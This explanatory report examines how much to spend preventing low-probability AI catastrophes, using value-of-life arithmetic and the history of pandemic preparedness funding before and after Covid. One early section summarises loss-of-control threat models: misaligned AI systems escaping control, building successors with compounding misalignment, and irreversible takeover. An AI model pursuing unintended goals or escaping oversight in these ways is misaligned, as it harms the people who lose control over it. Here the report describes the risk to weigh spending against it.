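# How Much to Spend on Preventing Low-Probability AI Catastrophes

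## The question and the quantities that decide it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that governments, companies and donors use to lower the risk of serious harm from AI systems. Much of it deals with familiar harms such as fraud or faulty advice. Part of it aims to prevent catastrophes, which are unlikely events that would kill a very large number of people, and in the worst case everyone. People who have thought hard about how large that part should be disagree widely. Some arguments imply no increase in spending, while others imply spending several percent of a country's economic output.

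In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) wrote that the question had at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. Jones then answered it with the tools that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution: a probability, a value for lives, and an estimate of what the spending achieves.

### A share of what?

In most of the scenarios he tries, Jones finds a case for spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. For the United States that comes to more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who described the work for Stanford's business school. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), instead asked large technology companies and public funders for at least a third of their AI research and development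 budgets. For a company with a research budget of $30 billion, a third would be $10 billion, or about 0.03% of US GDP, which is far less than Jones's 1%.

Companies often measure their safety work in compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a company's compute among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to customers, so safety's share can be measured against the total or against research alone. The AI company Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If research uses half of a company's compute, 6% of research is only 3% of the total. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the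 US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, would set a legal minimum for safety that starts near 5% of a company's total compute and rises to about 25%, so the 3% is the figure comparable to that minimum.

Dates can mislead as well. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", over four years, to the control of superintelligent AI. That was a share of a fixed stock. If the company's compute doubled every year, the promised amount would be little more than 1% of what it held at the end of the four years. (Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never got the compute.)

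A safety share is AI safety spending as a fraction of some total, and the number means very little without that total. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created, was about one part in four million of US GDP. The same sum would be three quarters of the budget of a foundation that gives away $10 million a year. For a donor, the natural total is a year's giving.

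### What could happen, and what the money buys

One way AI could lead to catastrophe is through misuse. Jones imagines people using a data center full of AI systems with the skill of the best biochemists to invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox. AI could give many people an ability that few have now. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, an expert group, warned in April 2026 that advanced models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

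The other way is loss of human control over AI systems, which Jones regards as the more speculative danger. The usual cause in these accounts is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Gan assumes that a more capable system is more likely to do this and better able to escape control, and that people can never regain control once they lose it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a gradual version, in which AI systems build their own successors and rare cases of misalignment compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood, until people lose control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, adds plain system failure as a route to mass harm. IISD's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists crime and disruption to jobs, which are serious but not catastrophes in this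 sense.

Either kind of event could stop short of extinction, so this report distinguishes global catastrophes from existential risks. A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If the survivors of a terrible pandemic rebuilt, the pandemic would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

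Alignment research is work to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has headings for two parts of this work: specifying what a system is for and verifying that it behaves accordingly. Some alignment research needs a lot of compute and access to the newest models, which favors the companies that own them. Independent researchers can pursue more conceptual approaches.

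Other safety work tries to limit the damage if alignment fails or someone misuses the model. Testers look for dangerous capabilities before a company releases a model, engineers monitor AI agents as they work, and biologists and security specialists build defenses against AI-enabled attacks. Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, because research that makes a model more dependable often makes it more capable too. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. It therefore proposes that companies publish nearly everything they do with their safety compute, so that rivals also benefit from any gain in capability.

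### Four quantities

How much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe depends on three quantities and a rule for combining them. The quantities are the probability of the catastrophe if nobody does anything more, the loss if it happens, and the amount by which a given sum would reduce that probability.

The most common rule uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 and a 99% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $10. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, normally uses this rule when the benefits are uncertain.

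Regulators sometimes set a ceiling on risk instead. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules cap the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour. In its own worked example for AI, the cap is about a 1% chance per month, for each of three companies, of an irreversible AI takeover. Gan's imaginary regulator does the reverse, fixing how much service customers must give up and getting as much safety as that allows. Neither approach settles how much society should be willing to sacrifice. Expected value gives an answer, but a contestable one when the probabilities are very small.

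### A town of 100,000 people

Suppose a town of 100,000 people faces a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, and can buy a measure that halves the chance. Without the measure, the expected number of deaths is 1% of 100,000, or 1,000. This figure is an average weighted by probability, since either everyone dies or no one does. The measure lowers the expected number to 500, so it saves 500 lives in expectation.

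The town now needs a way to compare lives with money. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is people's willingness to pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Someone who would pay $1,000 to lower that risk by one in 10,000 has a VSL of $10 million, roughly the figure in US policy. At that value the measure is worth

1% × 50% × 100,000 × $10 million = $5 billion,

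or $50,000 for each resident. That is more than half of a year's US output per person, which Gilson puts at around $86,000. It looks less odd once one remembers, as Jones points out, that income arrives every year while the payment protects all the remaining years of a life. Over ten years it comes to $5,000 per resident per year, about 6% of output.

The measure lowers the probability from 1% to 0.5%, a drop of 50 percent, or 0.5 percentage points. Its value depends on the drop in percentage points. Halving a risk of 0.01% is also a 50 percent cut, but in this town it would save five expected lives instead of 500.

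Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them makes the result wrong by a factor of ten.

| Change to the example | Value of the measure |
|---|---|
| No change | $5 billion |
| Disaster kills half the town | $2.5 billion |
| VSL is $5 million | $2.5 billion |
| Chance of disaster is 0.1% | $500 million |
| Measure removes 5% of the risk, not 50% | $500 million |
| Both of the last two changes | $50 million |

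Some of these inputs are much less certain than others. Jones uses a baseline risk of 1% for extinction over roughly the next decade, while Gan's main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for loss of control if AI development runs at full speed. These figures measure different things, but the gap between them matters far more than whether the value of a statistical life is set at $5 million or $10 million. Jones also tries a wide range of values for the effectiveness of spending, from no effect to a case where spending one year's GDP removes nearly all of the mitigable risk (the part of a risk that spending could remove).

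The disaster in the example could strike at once. If it is some years off, cost-benefit analysis discounts the benefit of preventing it by a fixed rate for each year of waiting, because money can earn a return in the meantime and people prefer good things sooner. The choice of rate matters little when the danger is expected soon, but it can nearly decide the answer when the danger is remote. If the disaster is ten years away, the $5 billion shrinks to about $3.7 billion at 3% a year, the rate in Gan's model, or to $4.5 billion at 1%, which is close to Jones's. If it is a century away, the figures are about $260 million and $1.8 billion.

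### The last dollar

A measure can be worth $5 billion without justifying $5 billion of spending. Suppose the town can buy protection in three installments of $1 billion each. The first lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.7%, the second to 0.55%, and the third to 0.5%. At $10 million per expected life saved, those steps are worth $3 billion, $1.5 billion and $500 million. The full program costs $3 billion and yields $5 billion, an average return of $1.67 per dollar. But the third installment returns only 50 cents per dollar, so the town does better to stop after the second.

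Before each installment, the town needs to know the marginal return, which is the benefit from the next dollar. Here $1 billion is worth spending only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points, because that saves 100 expected lives. This threshold is called the break-even effectiveness, and it falls as the population at risk grows. In a country of 300 million people facing the same kind of disaster, $1 billion would break even if it lowered the probability by about one in three million.

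Gan's model assumes diminishing returns to safety compute. Half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from zero to 5% therefore adds half of normal learning, while raising it from 5% to 10% adds only about a fifth. Gan assumed this curve rather than measuring it, but with any curve of the same general shape, the next dollar spent on safety will achieve less than the record of past work suggests.

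Falling returns also break the neat proportions of the table. Suppose that each extra dollar removes a constant fraction of whatever risk remains, and that the very first dollar yields *k* dollars of benefit. A little calculus then gives the best budget:

best budget = (ln *k* / *k*) × expected loss,

for any *k* above 1, and zero otherwise. The fraction peaks at about 37% when *k* is near 2.7. It is 23% when *k* is 10, and under 5% when *k* is 100. A remedy that barely works is not worth buying, and one that works superbly soon leaves little risk to remove, so the largest budgets go to remedies in between. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that 37% is a ceiling under fairly broad assumptions about information security, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to the control of AI agents. The town's expected loss is $10 billion, so its ceiling on those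 assumptions would be about $3.7 billion.

### Two meanings of "low probability"

The town's 1% is the chance that a disaster happens to a whole society. It is low in that the disaster probably won't happen, but the arithmetic shows that it is large enough to justify substantial spending by people who care only about their own lives.

"Low probability" can also refer to the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction, and $10 billion of safety work would reduce it to 0.9%, a drop of 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. A donor who gives $10,000 supplies a millionth of the money. If the gift achieves the average return on that spending, it has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. That chance is tiny because the gift is small, even though the risk of extinction itself is 1%.

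The two cases have the same expected value per dollar. With eight billion people alive, a $10,000 gift that buys a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all is worth eight lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, even though the donor can be almost certain that it will change nothing. Many people balk at this. Philosophers call it fanaticism to always prefer a tiny chance of a large enough gain to a sure modest one, and the worry applies much more strongly to the donor than to a government that pays the whole $10 billion for a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting extinction. Together, a million such donors would spend as much as the government and get the same chance.

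## Pandemic preparedness spending before Covid

Pandemics are the closest precedent for spending money to prevent a catastrophe that is unlikely in any given year. They are better documented than any AI risk because several have happened. Well before 2020, economists had estimated the expected losses from pandemic influenza, and expert panels had estimated the cost of measures to reduce the risk, but governments funded only some of them.

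### The expected yearly loss

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimated the average yearly loss from pandemic influenza from its frequency and severity, as insurers do for floods. Six influenza pandemics since the 1700s had each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 million to 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. For the yearly chance of another pandemic on that scale, the paper used an insurance-industry model's estimate of 0.5% to 1%.

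They then fitted a curve that gives the yearly probability of a pandemic at least as deadly as any chosen level. The curve has a fat tail, meaning extreme losses are likely enough to account for most of the average. At the severe end, a pandemic ten times as deadly is only about 20 times rarer. Across all severities, pandemics cause an average of about one extra death a year for every 10,000 people, or 720,000 deaths a year worldwide.

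A pandemic like that of 1918, killing 21 million to 33 million people once every 100 to 200 years, would contribute roughly 100,000 to 330,000 deaths a year to that average. At least half of the 720,000 must therefore come from pandemics that kill more people, and the evidence for those is mostly modeling.

Earlier studies had put the income lost to pandemics at about $80 billion a year on average. Much of that loss comes from fear of infection. The World Bank had estimated that a pandemic as severe as 1918's would cut world output by about 5%, and that people's efforts to avoid infection would cause some 60% of the fall. Fan and colleagues added the cost of the deaths, using a value of a statistical life (VSL) adjusted for age and national income, and reached a total of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income.

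Deaths thus make up around $420 billion of the total, or a little under $600,000 for each expected death, far below the roughly $10 million used in US policy. The value is lower because people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, and only 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths would occur in high-income countries. The three economists acknowledged that valuing lives this way is controversial, and they called their estimates of pandemic risk "relatively crude". They also concluded that preparedness should focus most strongly on influenza, but the next great pandemic came from a coronavirus.

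### What experts asked for

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, several panels estimated what better defenses would cost. In *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), the Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future called for an extra $4.5 billion a year, or about 65 cents per person, for public health systems, research and international coordination. It estimated the expected loss from pandemics at more than $60 billion a year, counting only economic output.

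Other estimates had different scopes. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* put the average cost of acceptable preparedness at $1.69 per person per year in most countries. An earlier World Bank release, carried by PreventionWeb, gave about $1 for low- and middle-income countries. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) cited a cost of $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for strengthening human and animal health systems.

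Each sum divided by the expected loss is the share of that loss the spending would have to prevent to break even.

| Yearly spending | Share to prevent, if the loss is $60 billion (output only) | Share to prevent, if the loss is $500 billion (deaths included) |
|---|---|---|
| $3.4 billion (health systems, upper figure) | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| $4.5 billion (the commission's request) | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| $13 billion ($1.69 for everyone alive in 2019) | 22% | 2.6% |

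These thresholds are low, especially when deaths are counted. But in making its case for investment, the commission never estimated how much of the loss its $4.5 billion would prevent. It argued instead that spending too much would still leave the world with better clinics and laboratories, which help against malaria and tuberculosis, while spending too little could be disastrous. It also pointed out that a single rule to make the 27 largest banks safer had direct costs of about $17 billion.

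Some evidence suggested that preparation worked on smaller outbreaks. The monitoring board credited preparation with Nigeria's rapid control of Ebola and South Korea's containment in 2018 of a second potential outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease. Neither disease spreads as easily as influenza.

The value of vaccinating against pandemic influenza depended heavily on the cost per person and on who was vaccinated. *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States* (Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda, 1999) projected 89,000 to 207,000 American deaths in the next pandemic, about 84% of them among the 15% of people at high risk. At $21 per person, vaccinating every age group would save society money. At $62, if a quarter of the population fell ill, vaccinating people outside the high-risk group would cost more than it saved.

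In September 2019 the monitoring board warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 million to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Covid emerged about three months later.

### What governments paid

Before Covid, 59 countries had written national plans for health security, and 51 had costed them. None had fully financed its plan, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board. The World Bank had set up an insurance fund to pay out early in an outbreak, but its conditions for payment were so strict that the monitoring board judged the scheme not to be working. The World Health Organization's emergency fund had run out of money during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

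The United States spent much more than most countries. The government kept no running total, but *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson 2017) estimated federal health security funding at $12.9 billion for fiscal year 2017, almost $800 million less than the year before. Only about 10% of it, or $1.3 billion, was specifically for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases. Over half went to programs that address many threats, and about a fifth went to programs for nuclear and radiological threats.

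If the US faced the average loss that Fan and colleagues found for high-income countries, a little over 0.3% of income, its expected loss was about $60 billion a year. The dedicated spending was about 2% of that, or about an eighth if the general-purpose programs are included.

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress created large grants for state and local health departments and for hospitals, but both had shrunk by the time Covid arrived. The state and local grant began at $940 million in fiscal 2002 and had fallen by 31% by 2017. Hospital funding fell from $515 million in 2003 to $275 million in 2020. PolitiFact calculated that, adjusted for inflation, the two programs together shrank from over $2 billion to just under $1 billion. The state and local grant was still only $735 million in fiscal 2026, according to Trust for America's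 Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026).

### Why the money fell short

In *Global security and pandemic risk*, Summers, one of the three economists behind the $500 billion estimate, described a 2016 speech in which he had called pandemics the issue with "the highest ratio of seriousness to policy preparation". Governments had been warned, so ignorance explains little of the gap between the threat and their preparation for it.

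Preparedness spending rose and fell with attention to the threat. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and began pressing for stronger defenses. Large funding came only after real attacks, and it shrank as they receded into the past. Peter Sands, chair of the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, wrote in the preface to its report *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017) that "the mark of success is that nothing happens". This makes a preparedness budget hard to defend against more visible needs. Part of the benefit also goes abroad, because a country that stops an outbreak protects its neighbors, who may have paid nothing.

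Elections may make this worse. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. The study covered natural disasters such as floods and storms in more than 3,000 counties, over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, it compared the incumbent party's vote with disaster damage and with federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before the election, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national swings and the party's previous vote.

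Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the incumbent party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. They found little evidence that voters' impatience explained this, since projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for collective needs such as clearing debris. Disease surveillance and laboratories are also collective goods, so spending on them would probably win few votes.

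Over the two decades to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra compared counties' preparedness funding with their later disaster damage. A 1% increase in funding, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage over the next four-year election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar of funding. Including the benefits in later cycles, with 4% interest and 6% yearly depreciation, raised the total to about $15 per dollar.

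The $15 estimate is often quoted without its margin of error. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37 return within one election cycle, so the spending probably paid for itself, but it is unclear by how much. The estimate is also an average, and the best projects may have come first. If every further 1% of spending kept cutting damage by 0.105%, the return within one election cycle would fall to $1 per dollar spent once the budget had grown about sixfold, to about $1.2 billion a year. The damage measured was to property and crops, and pandemics are too rare for the same test.

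Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which draws on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, suggests that legislators could win votes by funding preparedness. Spending could still be low, because legislators act on what they believe voters want.

### Swine flu in 1976 and antivirals in 2009

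Governments did sometimes act early, and two of those cases are the skeptics' best evidence. In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Fearing a repeat of 1918, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine between October and December. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyze, for every 100,000 people who received it. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died. The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job, and the government, which had accepted legal liability for the vaccine, spent years settling claims.

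The program was a more defensible bet than its reputation suggests. It cost close to $800 million in today's money, or $1.1 billion if the 30 deaths are valued at $10 million each and the nonfatal injuries are left out. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 89,000 Americans, the low end of the range that Meltzer and colleagues later projected, and vaccination would have saved half of them. Those lives would be worth $445 billion, so the program was worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic was above about one in 400.

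*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg for the federal health department, makes the stronger criticism that officials treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. If the government had made the doses but waited for signs of spread before giving them, it would have kept most of the protection and avoided the injuries. In 2009, US officials made the two decisions separately.

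Governments were right about the threat of a pandemic, which arrived in 2009, but they knew much less about whether the antivirals they stockpiled would work. Britain spent £424 million on oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, or nearly £7 per person, according to its National Audit Office. The US spent more than $1 billion on antivirals. Much of the trial data on oseltamivir was still unpublished when governments bought it. In 2014 a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, but found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. A reanalysis of trial data in *The Lancet* the next year did find fewer admissions among people with confirmed influenza, so its effect on admissions is still disputed.

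The 2009 virus also proved milder than officials had feared, though the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board put its economic cost at $45 billion to $55 billion. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without cause. Such criticism gives a minister good reason to hesitate the next time. Its effect on budgets is harder to find. US state and local grants were already falling before 2009, and Congress had spent heavily after the anthrax letters despite the memory of 1976.

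## What Covid cost and what was spent on preparedness afterwards

Covid killed about 1.3 million people in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide, according to the counts Jones cites. After it, economists could add up what a severe pandemic had cost a rich country instead of having to model it, though the total still depended heavily on assumptions.

### The $16 trillion estimate

The best-known estimate of Covid's total cost to the United States is $16 trillion. The Harvard economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published it in October 2020, when the provisional death count was about 190,000. The *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"* shows how they reached it.

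Cutler and Summers attributed $7.6 trillion of Covid's cost to lost output. They compared the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecasts from before and after the virus arrived and added up the gap for 2020 to 2030. Only a fifth of that gap fell in 2020, and the rest depended on the economy taking a decade to recover.

Damage to health made up the other $8.6 trillion. Cutler and Summers expected 625,000 deaths by the fall of 2021 and valued each at $7 million, for a total of $4.4 trillion. They expected 3.2 million people to survive severe illness, a third of them with complications that would reduce their quality of life by 35%, and valued that loss at $2.6 trillion. Surveys suggested that the number of adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression had risen by 79 million since 2019. Cutler and Summers valued one year of these symptoms at $20,000 per person, or $1.6 trillion in total.

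Covid's total cost to the US was as much as 90% of a year's GDP and four times the output lost in the Great Recession, according to the Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 will cost U.S. $16 trillion, almost a full year's GDP* (2020). Eighteen months later, the think tank Institute for Progress' *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) used better data and also estimated the total at about $16 trillion, but its components were very different.

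| Part of the US cost, in trillions | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | Institute for Progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 | $1.3–2.4 |
| Early deaths | $4.4 | $3.3–6.5 |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 | $0.8–2.9 |
| Mental health | $1.6 | $2.3–6.3 |
| Lost schooling | not counted | $0.8–1.7 |
| Economic cost of relief programs | not counted | $1.0–1.9 |
| Total | about $16 | about $10–22 |

The two totals match partly by luck. The economy recovered much faster than the budget office had forecast, but more people died than Cutler and Summers had expected, and the mental health effects lasted longer. Lost output is only about an eighth of the newer total. Most of the rest is the value of lives and health, so the total depends mainly on the value assigned to a year of healthy life. The Institute for Progress valued it at about $500,000, following the US health department's method.

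The worldwide figures are rougher. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites estimates of $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future earnings lost to school closures, and 7 million to 13 million excess deaths. If each death is valued at $1.3 million, the paper's global average value of a statistical life, the total is between $33 trillion and $48 trillion.

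### What people gave up, and what they would have paid

What people sacrificed for protection also indicates how much they valued it. Jones notes that Americans in effect spent nearly 4% of GDP on Covid, through reduced economic activity, against a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 13 years of one person's output per death, or $1.1 million at the output per person Jones uses. US agencies value a life at about nine times that. On the face of it, people wanted far less protection than official policy assumes.

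But nobody chose the 4%, and Jones says there is little sense that it was the right amount. The division also uses the 0.3% of people who died despite the precautions, but calculating a price for safety requires the number of deaths the precautions prevented, which no one could observe.

Some of the output would have disappeared under any policy. In Kaplan, Moll and Violante's (2020) model of the US economy, the economic costs were large whether the government imposed lockdowns or let people decide for themselves, although they fell on different people. People who chose to stay home were mostly protecting themselves. Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of pandemics* (2020) describes an economic model of epidemics in which infected people take too little account of the risk they pose to others. The best containment policy in that model makes the recession worse but saves about 600,000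 American lives. So even the output people gave up voluntarily is a poor measure of how much it would have been worth giving up collectively.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, took a different approach. They started from the value that US agencies already place on small reductions in risk and worked out what people should be willing to give up to avoid Covid's deaths entirely. To a first approximation,

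share of one year's consumption = *δ* × *v* × *LE*,

where *δ* is the added chance of dying, *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and *LE* is the number of years the victims would otherwise have lived. They set *v* at 6, because the Environmental Protection Agency's figures implied about $185,000 for a year of life when consumption per person was $31,000. They put *LE* at 14.5 years, since Covid mostly killed older people. If 0.44% of the population would have died, the formula gives 0.44% × 6 × 14.5, or 38%.

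That is too high, because cuts in consumption hurt more as they get deeper. Hall and colleagues model this with a curve that turns a first answer of *a* into *a*/(1 + *a*), so 38% falls to 28%. With the mortality rate of 0.81% from an early Imperial College London study, the corrected answer is 41%.

Jones later described the 28% as a share of GDP, but the original calculation uses consumption, which is smaller. On figures for late 2019, 28% of consumption was about $4.1 trillion, or a fifth of GDP. This figure values removing the entire risk with certainty, which no available policy could do. Estimates of the value of the lives at stake also vary widely. Hall and colleagues' higher mortality rate implies $6.1 trillion, while Luigi Zingales got $65 trillion by assuming 7.2 million deaths and 50 years of life lost per victim.

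### The case for spending more

The $16 trillion figure allows a simple check on any proposed budget. If a program lowers the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, it is worth

0.2% × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

to the United States, about two and a half times what the federal government spent on all health security in 2017. However, 0.2 points is a big reduction. Glennerster and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid at about 1%, so the program would have to remove a fifth of the risk.

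The Institute for Progress wrote that cutting the chance of a future pandemic by "just 1%" would be worth at least $50 billion, based on a cautious estimate of $5 trillion in losses. That figure is correct for a cut of one percentage point. Cutting a yearly risk from 1% to 0.99% would be worth only $500 million a year.

Requests for preparedness money were much larger after Covid than before. In 2021 a panel that Summers co-chaired for the G20 called for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for five years. That September the White House proposed a $65.3 billion program over seven to ten years, and in 2022 it asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, or $17.6 billion a year. By the simple check, that last request would have paid for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a Covid-sized pandemic by 0.11 percentage points.

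Cutler and Summers also argued for spending during a pandemic. CBS News reported their estimate that testing 30 million Americans a week for a year and tracing the contacts of those infected would cost about $100 billion, save 233,000 lives and avoid nearly $3 trillion in losses. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020) puts the return at no less than 30 times the cost. These projections assumed that the virus was already spreading.

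Glennerster and colleagues made the most detailed case for paying in advance. It took two years from the detection of Covid to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world, and most of that time was spent expanding production after regulators had approved the vaccines. So they proposed spending $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to build factories and stockpile supplies before the next pandemic. This would add capacity for 24 billion vaccine courses a year, enough to cover 70% of the world's population within six months even if much of the capacity proved unsuitable for the vaccines that worked. Between pandemics, the owners could rent out the factories to make other vaccines.

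They started with 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have usable records of deaths and duration. They used the long record to estimate the proportion of small epidemics to large ones, and the most recent 20 years to estimate the current rate. They capped severity at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, valued deaths at the world average of $1.3 million, and discounted future amounts at 4% a year. Expected losses averaged $712 billion a year, nearly three quarters of it from deaths. That average includes the growth of future incomes, so the expected loss in the first year is lower, at about $430 billion. This is a little under the $500 billion that Fan and colleagues estimated before Covid.

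The calculation includes a one-in-five chance that no vaccine works and assumes that even a successful one can prevent only half of the remaining harm. The program reaches its target about seven months sooner than if building began only when the next pandemic hit and then went as fast as possible. It brings $539 billion more in benefits for $35 billion more in costs, after rental income, so the net gain is $504 billion.

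They also tried smaller and larger programs, and the results show how returns diminish.

| Up-front spending | Net gain over waiting | Net gain per additional up-front dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $303 billion | $10.10 |
| $60 billion | $504 billion | $6.70 |
| $113 billion | $705 billion | $3.80 |

Even in the largest program, the last dollar spent still pays for itself. The conclusion also holds if the inputs are far off. If a vaccine could prevent only 30% of the remaining harm, the net gain from the $60 billion program would still be $288 billion. Waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were at least 20 times rarer than estimated.

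A country that builds capacity early competes less for scarce supplies later. This helps other countries, so they are tempted to let it pay. Yet Glennerster and colleagues found that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, even if it acted alone. If costs scale with population, the US share of the up-front spending would be about $2.5 billion.

### What governments paid

Congress enacted neither of the large White House requests. It had already committed $4.6 trillion to Covid relief, about 70 times the cost of the 2021 preparedness plan. Most of the relief was transfers to households and businesses, which are not a cost to society the way building laboratories is. Still, the comparison shows that money was available once the emergency began.

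Some of the vaccine capacity built during Covid was soon lost. By 2023, manufacturers were closing plants that made mRNA vaccines or converting them to other uses. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus and are relatively easy to adapt to a new one. In 2025 the US health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that the vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. It also canceled support for Moderna's bird flu vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues had proposed putting a third of their vaccine capacity into mRNA and the rest into other methods, because no one can know in advance which will work.

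In July 2026 the federal agencies responsible for health emergencies said they needed $53.3 billion over the next three fiscal years, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. If funding stays flat, they will get about $20 billion. The agency that develops vaccines and drugs for such emergencies has $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026 and wants $13.7 billion in 2027. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply chains, objected that the agencies' document contained no coherent plan of action.

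The gap between $53.3 billion and $20 billion is about $11 billion a year. If all of it were spent on pandemics, it would break even by lowering the yearly chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by 0.07 percentage points, about a fourteenth of the present risk. However, some of it would go toward chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Large increases also look unlikely. Faust (2026) wrote in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again* that the White House was again seeking deep cuts to health agencies, and that Congress, which had refused them the year before, would refuse again.

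The main new international source of money for preparedness is the World Bank-hosted Pandemic Fund, which makes grants to low- and middle-income countries. Devex reported that the fund started in 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, against an estimated funding gap of $10.5 billion a year. A second round of fundraising aimed for at least $2 billion. The United States offered $667 million, according to Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024), but Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reported that pledges had reached only $982 million after an event in Brazil.

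By June 2026 donors had pledged nearly $3 billion to the Pandemic Fund, which had awarded $1.4 billion in grants (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Spread over the years since the fund's launch, the pledges come to about $800 million a year, or 8% of the estimated gap. The fund advertises a portfolio of $11.5 billion, but $4 billion comes from the recipient countries' own budgets and $6.1 billion from other international lenders and donors, some of which they might have spent anyway. Countries applied for more than six times the money available, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026). *Priya Basu, the Pandemic Fund* (2026), a podcast from the Washington research center CSIS, described the fund's finances as "fragile and voluntary", though the fund still had the Trump administration's support.

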